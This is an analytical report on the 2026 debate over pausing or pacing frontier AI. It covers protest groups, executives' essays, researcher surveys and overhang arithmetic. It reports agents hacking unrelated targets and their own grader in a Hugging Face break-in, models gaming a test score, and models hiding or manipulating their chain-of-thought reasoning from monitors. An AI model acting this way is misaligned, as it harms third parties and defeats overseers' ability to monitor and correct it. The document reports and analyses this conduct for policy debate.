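Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and was never an AI researcher. She spent years organizing for effective altruism and worked on wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. FLI's pause letter and the polls that followed it in 2023 convinced her that the public would support a pause, and she founded PauseAI US to campaign for one. She says her side has always wanted an indefinite pause that lasts until development is safe, rather than the six months FLI proposed.

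In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore writes that campaigning for a pause lost her a job and a community that had been like an extended family. She thinks technical safety research will only be worth much after a pause, when regulators outside the companies have real power. She also thinks that people who join a company to reform it are quickly captured by it. She argues that campaigning does some good even if it never wins a pause, because it shifts the Overton window and makes weaker safety measures easier to pass. She complains that her former allies stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as proof that protest does not work.

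Several readers thanked Elmore and regretted that effective altruism had not backed grassroots campaigning. Others thought her tone drove away people who already agreed with her. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, she publicly commented with one word, "Sellout". One reader of her essay suggested that the disagreement was mostly about facts: how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work people can do inside companies, and how likely disaster is. Another asked her for figures on what her campaigning had achieved and cost. Such figures would be hard to produce, but without them neither Elmore nor her critics can show whether an extra dollar does more good spent on a protest or on a laboratory.

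### The few former employees who took part

Coxon is the clearest case of a former employee of a leading AI company joining a protest in person. He spoke to demonstrators outside Anthropic in November 2026. Former OpenAI employee Gretchen Krueger has supported campaigning by volunteering for her brother David's nonprofit, but that does not show that she marched.

Reports of the March protest suggest that there were others. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) mentions former AI lab employees in the crowd but names none. Futurism refers to "former tech industry workers", who may never have worked on AI. The marches are therefore much weaker evidence of opinion inside the companies than the resignations or the employees' open letter.

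### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Elmore's American organization is legally separate from PauseAI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI keeps to lawful methods such as marches and meetings with legislators. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told a London march in early 2026 that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In response to safety researchers who doubt that a movement can win anything, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a major reason nobody tries to stop the race is the belief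 that nobody can.

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner both belonged to PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but Elmore refused. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Stop AI then targeted OpenAI, and police jailed Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises.

Having a name similar to Stop AI's has caused trouble for PauseAI. One reader of Elmore's essay blamed her group for interrupting a talk and calling the speaker a murderer, then withdrew the remark after learning that Stop AI had done it. Elmore replied that Stop AI had practically stolen her group's name.

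Stop AI had a more serious crisis in November 2025, when Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to go to its offices and murder people. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. The leaders' dispute with Kirchner supports the claim that nonviolence was the group's policy, but also shows that the group could not ensure every member followed that policy.

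### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

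He had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Elmore said the server was separate from the channels her American group uses for organizing, and that he had never held any official role. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told that it would, and stopped posting there several months before the attack. These accounts, which come from the groups themselves, show that he had contact with both, but not that either influenced what he allegedly did.

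Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of both groups, told Goldman that the influence need not be direct. She said Elmore never advocates violence, but that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers. Denying that Moreno-Gama was a member does not answer this, because people can hear the message without joining. Her explanation is possible, but one attack is not enough evidence to establish how often such warnings lead to violence, or whether they did in his case. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence against oil executives that her theory might predict.

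Campaigners' statements about violence are easier to judge than the effect of predicting extinction. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

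Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that ask for regulation or a pause like violent ones. He thought it would be wrong to blame an attack on their mere existence, and that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. She wanted to keep organizing nonviolent protests to give people "something other than violence to do".

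## Company staff who ask for a slower pace and not a halt

Far more AI company employees have asked for a way to slow development than have resigned over it or joined a march. They made the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, and several of their bosses asked for something similar over the following months.

### What the July letter requested

The letter came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 in early August. Signers included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and employees of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within about a day.

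The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The phrase "automated AI development" limits the request to AI that does AI research. The signers didn't specify a speed, a date or an event that should trigger a slowdown, so both people who wanted to slow down at once and people who hoped never to use the tools could sign.

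They asked only for tools because of competition. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they wrote, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating even when certain that the other will cooperate. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic can win its customers by carrying on, and vice versa. In the stag hunt that Bagiński and Buteau described, by contrast, a hunter who is sure of the other's help wants to cooperate. Public statements may be enough to solve a stag hunt, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma need somebody to check what they are doing and penalize cheating.

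Fortune (2026) suggests that the signers may also have worded the letter carefully because of recent government action. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities.

Some journalists overstated the signers' request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by 6abc, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Notebookcheck, a technology site, more accurately described the request as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary.

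### Pachocki's evidence from inside OpenAI

Jakub Pachocki (2026) explained his own worries in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences.

He described two ways developers currently train models to behave well, and a weakness in each. One is to have an AI grade a model's actions against written principles and reward the model for following them. This works well on average, but the model may not apply the principles in situations its training didn't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. The other is to steer a model towards the well-behaved examples in the text it first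 learned from. If developers then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI needs to see when a model is going wrong. Its main technique is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI rewards good results but tries not to grade the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

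Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. He gave no figures for the decline, but his account is more credible than a general warning because it is an awkward admission for a chief scientist to make about his company's main safety technique. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired the following month, had raised the same problem.

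Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

He did not want OpenAI to stop. He thought the strongest argument for building much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before hostile agents break in. OpenAI also continues to direct its research towards self-improvement, the development he most wants everyone to approach slowly, because he believes the company can't stay at the frontier otherwise. He admitted that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily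 the right thing for the field as a whole.

The automation was far from complete. According to OpenAI figures from the same week, reported by Fortune (2026), experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, but more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed human help.

### Amodei's three steps

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei cited it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the industry to begin slowing down. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of research progress, though, because a team can write much more code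 without making proportionally more discoveries.

His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess about future capabilities, and the twelve months end in September 2027.

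He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
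2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to use the time to operate more carefully, improve alignment, test models more thoroughly and study what happens inside them. He also supported stronger protection against model theft and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that China would not catch up in the meantime.

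### The replies and what companies did by December

The day before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. After the essay, Altman agreed publicly and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model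 to build the next one.

According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg called on every company, including Meta, to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers instead of for self-improvement. This would limit only the share of compute that goes to self-improvement, so a company that kept such research to 10% of its chips would still double that research whenever it doubled its chips.

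The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The White House did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in the short term. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that pausing had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

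At Anthropic, six researchers from the evaluation group METR have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators at both companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

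UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up part of the lost time.

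In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law because voluntary measures bind only the companies that choose them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He wrote in a public post that the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. In his essay, Amodei opposes most such overrides. Anthropic's lobbying in the next Congress will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

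### How much time the proposed waits would buy

Under pacing, companies keep training and selling models. The main restriction Amodei proposes on self-improvement is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that critical capabilities are four generations of models away and each generation takes six months.

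| Wait after each generation | Total delay | Critical capabilities arrive after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24 months |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic now | 56 days | About 26 months |
| 60 days | 240 days | About 32 months |
| 90 days | 360 days | About 36 months |

Only the 90-day wait comes close to adding the extra year that Amodei wants. Even that estimate of the delay is probably too high, because engineers could keep designing the next model during the wait with help from older ones. But a fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If a generation of models took only two months to develop, a 90-day wait would make the process two and a half times as long.

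Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods too short. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is probably right, given six-month model generations.

### Who would set the speed

In Amodei's plan, governments would write the rules and could block a model that failed independent tests. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not trust him to lead the effort, because Anthropic was leading the race when he proposed slowing it and was about to sell shares to the public. A shared limit on pace could protect the leader from competitors trying to catch up. That conflict of interest is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

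AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that regulators limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and a rule might, for example, require each company to keep the existential risk from its work below 1% per month. The risk would accumulate, so a company that used its full allowance would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a year and 21% in two years. A longer transition could therefore be more dangerous than a short one, unless regulators also capped the total risk. The group says its plan would need more preparation than simpler rules. Assessors would also have to estimate risks that nobody can yet calculate reliably.

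OpenAI prefers to measure capability. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. One would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with the limit rising as confidence in safety grows. The other would require companies to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests.

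Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A regulator could check this easily, though companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way. But perplexity mainly reflects what a model learned in its initial training. Later training can make the model much better at long tasks, such as hacking, without lowering its perplexity.

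Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman don't think companies alone should decide how far AI may surpass people. In their first principle, they still assume that companies will build superintelligence and that rules will limit how far it goes. FLI's 2025 Statement would forbid companies to build it until two conditions were met.

### What would turn pacing into a stop

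Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice the danger in time. He also thinks Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and he could oppose the pause only on his other two grounds, that AI has great benefits and that careful developers can make it safe.

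OpenAI has come closer to naming a test. It wants the first capability threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models, which Pachocki says is already getting harder. If his researchers don't find a better way to monitor models, a strict regulator could hold the company at that threshold indefinitely. But OpenAI hasn't said how good the monitoring must be or where the threshold lies, so a lenient regulator could allow the same models.

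Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also did not say when he would stop development. On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's choices over the next year would matter greatly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it was hard to imagine keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a system 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only problem was making it safe.

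Wang's evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic had announced two days earlier after working with the company's Claude model. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research was much less demanding than such a proof and that models would soon automate it. Pachocki notes in his essay that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to judge, which is a reason for caution about Wang's prediction. Mathematicians can check a proof, but choosing a promising experiment depends more on judgement.

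Wang's warning is compatible with a halt, but he didn't ask for one. A company could accept both of his limits and still build a system that improved itself under some constraints, or one 100 times smarter than people. He said the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path", but he didn't say whether Meta was on it. When he explained himself the next day, he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and for signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government.

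### Whether slowing down makes the danger smaller

David Krueger responded to Amodei's first essay by warning that a slowdown would not avert disaster. He blames competition for much of the danger, and slower progress would not remove companies' incentive to hand decisions over to AI, though it would give people more time to object.

MIRI kept demanding an international halt after the employees' letter and the executives' calls. Its argument about untested methods also applies to a slower pace, because after an extra year or two developers would still have to trust alignment methods they had tried only on weaker systems. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who object to regulating model by model, add that Amodei's checks might give companies a stamp of approval while they continued dangerous development.

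Senator Bernie Sanders put the objection more simply when he said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Amodei would reject the comparison because he doesn't think the danger is something that can't be changed. In his November essay, he argues that developers can make the risk very small by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seems wrong. Pacing reduces the risk if safety research improves steadily with time, because each month of delay before a dangerous model arrives allows more progress, but it only postpones the disaster if the research can't solve the problem in a year or two.

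Pachocki says OpenAI's advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been closely linked to advances in AI itself. For example, researchers could read a model's chain of thought only once they had built models that reasoned in words. If this remains true, a slowdown would also slow some of the safety work it is meant to help, and a long halt would delay that work more. But researchers may still have more to learn from today's models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine".

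Pacing also has practical advantages over a halt. Companies have already begun some of it, can keep developing medicines and other useful products meanwhile, and don't have to agree that extinction is likely. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead to slow down without losing the lead to China. If he is right, the two companies could gain some time before any treaty existed, though they would gain less time if their lead were closer to the six months MIRI's treaty team estimated.

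People who want a halt can also support pacing because governments would need some of the same methods and legal powers to stop AI development as to slow it. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the July letter's request even though he wants more than its signers asked for. Evaluators inside companies would learn how to check what a developer is training, and a law that let regulators block a model would give them a power they would also need in a halt. Governments would still have much to build, since MIRI's draft treaty also depends on a register of AI chips and on inspections in China, which six researchers with access to Anthropic cannot provide.

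## How other safety researchers and funders answered

Surveys can also reach people who have not made their views public through open letters or resignations. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction risks, surveyed attendees before the meeting. Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers.

### What safety leaders think

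The respondents' median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. Half thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

The organizers asked where the field should put more effort, not whether anyone should pause or stop. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on the danger that AI systems will seize power themselves, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. They also picked up to three fields, out of 14, that most needed extra resources. They most often chose advocacy,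 policy work and campaigns aimed at companies, while technical safety research came tenth, with 15%.

This fits Malo Bourgon's judgement at MIRI that the field should put more effort into politics, but it's weak evidence of support for a halt. "Advocacy" could mean advocacy for safety standards, and a question about extra resources disadvantages a field that already gets a lot of money. One respondent wrote that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have been a separate category, and would have given it "much more". This person admitted it was "a heavy lift" but thought every plan for proceeding at full speed looked fragile.

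Critics doubted that the attendees represented the field. One thought they represented perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks, and complained that the organizers had invited like-minded people and polled them after giving them memos about human takeover to read. An organizer accepted that the group was selected but thought many had answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed five schools of thought, including the people around MIRI and PauseAI, and suggested judging such a meeting by whether it invited each school's fiercest opponents of the consensus, such as Holly Elmore and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An attendee said that about half of the five schools were decently represented. If few people from MIRI or PauseAI took part, the survey probably understates how much of the field wants a halt. But the critic's list also included academic machine learning, and more academics would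 probably have lowered the estimates of danger.

### What other AI researchers think

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, where Katja Grace worked, surveyed a far larger group, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

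The assumption about all projects is useful because it removes the fear of falling behind a rival. Even so, slightly more researchers wanted to speed up than to slow down. Stopping wasn't an option, but someone who wanted a halt would presumably have chosen "much slower", and hardly anyone did. These answers are three years old and predate the events that changed Dario Amodei's mind.

Later surveys used different questions. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers before the first reasoning models came out. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. Someone can disagree with that and be happy with the present speed, so the four in ten can't all be counted as favouring a slowdown.

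The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to asking about a halt. Its survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* says a notable minority wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control the results, while the majority either opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable. Those are different opinions, because someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable might welcome one if MIRI's treaty team turned out to be right about inspections.

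The most recent poll looks the most favourable to campaigners. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, soon after the summer's incidents and the September resignations. Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This appears to be the same poll, and if so, just over a tenth of respondents, or about a dozen people, wanted to stop. With a sample of 103, even a random poll could be off by ten percentage points. Almost half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

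Estimates of extinction risk vary even more between surveys. The two earliest figures in the table below come from a 2022 forecasting exercise that Grace and colleagues cite. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, gives the results of AI Impacts' newest survey, which had 1,580 usable responses. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University.

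| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same exercise | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causing extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
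| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Published March 2026 | The AI researchers' question, with "unimpeded" added | 40–60% |

The groups in the table differ too much for it to show a steady rise in alarm. People who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried than average, and people who think the danger is small rarely become AI safety leaders. The safety leaders also counted nuclear war, pandemics and all other risks, whereas the researchers were asked only about AI. Only the two surveys of published researchers can be compared directly. Between them, the median doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%.

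The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its question about extinction. Of those asked about AI advances in general, 47% put the chance above 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about people losing control of advanced AI. Yet extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

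AI Impacts' surveys may also miss the people closest to frontier AI. Only about 10% of invitees replied to the newest survey, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. But knowledge of safety arguments may matter more than familiarity with AI. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the AI experts who knew least about safety arguments were also the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may choose to study them.

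Field also gave respondents answer options better suited to this debate. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they could say that people should never build AGI, should build it "eventually, but not soon", should build it soon but not as fast as possible, or should build it as fast as possible. But people who want a halt, a conditional prohibition or much slower pacing could all choose "eventually, but not soon". To measure support for a halt, a survey would have to describe who stops, who enforces the halt and what ends it.

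### Whether current methods could solve alignment

Many safety researchers who reject a halt think alignment is hard but ordinary research may be enough. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, said in an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI that it was unreasonable to treat technical progress as hopeless. He argued that people have often underestimated how fast science would advance, and that nobody can know that alignment is harder than making AI more capable. He also doubted that the world could solve alignment without experimenting on AI, and compared trying to do so to asking medieval theologians to work out the laws of physics without experiments.

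MIRI's draft treaty would allow some experiments, on old models and small new ones. A reader replied to Ngo that solving alignment early does no harm, while building superintelligence before alignment is solved could be fatal. If nobody knows which will come first, that is a reason to delay superintelligence. The reader also suspected that many optimists would lose confidence if superintelligence were less than two years away. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

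Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, wanted stronger evidence that ordinary research must fail. Clara Collier wrote in Asterisk Magazine that AI had changed completely since Yudkowsky began writing about it, yet his conclusions had stayed the same. She pointed out that today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. This might make them easier to align than the hand-written programs in his early essays. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not taken enough account of a decade of progress.

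A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how AI was built. An AI capable of ending all wars or inventing longevity drugs would be hard to make safe in any case, the employee said, and it would be far easier to build one that didn't care about human beings than one that did. This answer explains why the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed, but it doesn't show that learning from human text makes no difference.

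Another reader accused the employee of defending a milder claim than the book's. This reader said that a system can be hard to make safe without killing everybody, since it might strike a deal with people, or have no real goals and do as it is told. The reader argued that MIRI could not rule out these cases without evidence about how real AI systems work. One sympathetic reader thought the book made its case harder than necessary by describing AI preferences as alien. That reader argued that a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's wishes would differ from everyone else's.

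The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, disputed the comparison between AI training and evolution. They argued that evolution could only alter DNA, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network, which gives developers much finer control. A critic of their essay replied that developers have this control only in principle. In practice, the critic said, they choose a fairly simple rule for scoring the outputs and let an automatic process adjust the connections, and a rule that simple could easily be encoded in DNA.

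The MIRI employee also said the institute's predictions about deception and cheating were coming true, but AI researchers knew about cheating before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a target and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting points. MIRI therefore deserves less credit for foresight than its staff claim. But the example also counts against the optimists, because 28 years later OpenAI's models still broke into another company while pursuing a test score.

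Some people who reject the book's certainty still see a serious risk of catastrophe. One AI safety researcher in these discussions put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who estimates that a takeover would kill around half of the people alive and has about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next decade. That is far below the book's certainty that everyone dies, but close to Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Few people would accept such odds from any other industry, so showing that the book is too certain doesn't show that a halt would be unreasonable.

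### Whether rivals would carry on

Campaigners usually answer worries about China by saying they want a worldwide halt. One participant in the debate with Ngo thought this answer overlooked how attractive AI is. Governments never agreed on a worldwide pause in building nuclear weapons, which are expensive and almost never usable. Advanced AI would be useful every day, so a government would have more reason to cheat.

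This person also argued that a pause in only the United States and Europe could help competitors. Laid-off researchers would take their companies' secrets to foreign laboratories. If Nvidia had to stop making its best AI chips, the factories that produce them would have room for orders from foreign chip designers. This is a strong objection to a national pause, including the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, unless export controls prevent both outcomes.

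This objection is weaker against a treaty. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence that nobody can control would be useless to the state that built it. Two governments that both believed this would each have a selfish reason to stop and a reason to watch the other. If only one believed it, the other would see a chance to win. The political chances of a halt therefore depend heavily on whether officials in Washington and Beijing come to share MIRI's view of the danger, and most AI researchers surveyed are far less certain of it than MIRI is.

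### Compute overhang

Alignment researchers already worried before 2023 that chips could pile up during a pause and make the first model trained afterwards far more capable than the last one before it, a problem known as a compute overhang.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI chips doubles every year and that better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve. The effective size of the largest possible training run then grows fourfold a year. If today's largest model is size 1, then without a pause companies train models of size 4, 16 and 64 over three years, and people can study each one before the next arrives. With a three-year pause on large training runs, the next model could be size 64.

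| What continues during the three-year pause | Growth from chips | Growth from algorithms | Largest possible run afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production and algorithm research | 8 times | 8 times | 64 |
| Algorithm research only | None | 8 times | 8 |
| Chip production only | 8 times | None | 8 |
| Neither | None | None | 1 |

In this example, freezing the number of chips removes most of the jump but not all of it, because algorithms keep improving. To prevent the whole jump, governments would also have to restrict research, which looks like the hardest part of MIRI's draft treaty to enforce. The draft tracks new chips more than it limits their number, so its signatories could still build up a large stock. David Krueger's proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips would solve the hardware problem, but it would make a later restart slower and more expensive.

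The overhang does not make dangerous AI arrive earlier, because in the example a model of size 64 is possible after three years with or without the pause. The pause gives researchers three more years to study size 1, but they lose the experience of working with sizes 4 and 16. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety researchers can still learn from existing models. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki lean different ways on that question.

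Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they let the largest training run grow fourfold every six months, companies would reach 64 times the starting size after eighteen months, training intermediate models along the way. A pause that collapses is more dangerous, because nobody would be enforcing those steps. A large stock of idle chips also makes cheating more rewarding, because a country that broke the agreement could use all of them at once. Limiting chip production therefore matters more if the agreement is fragile.

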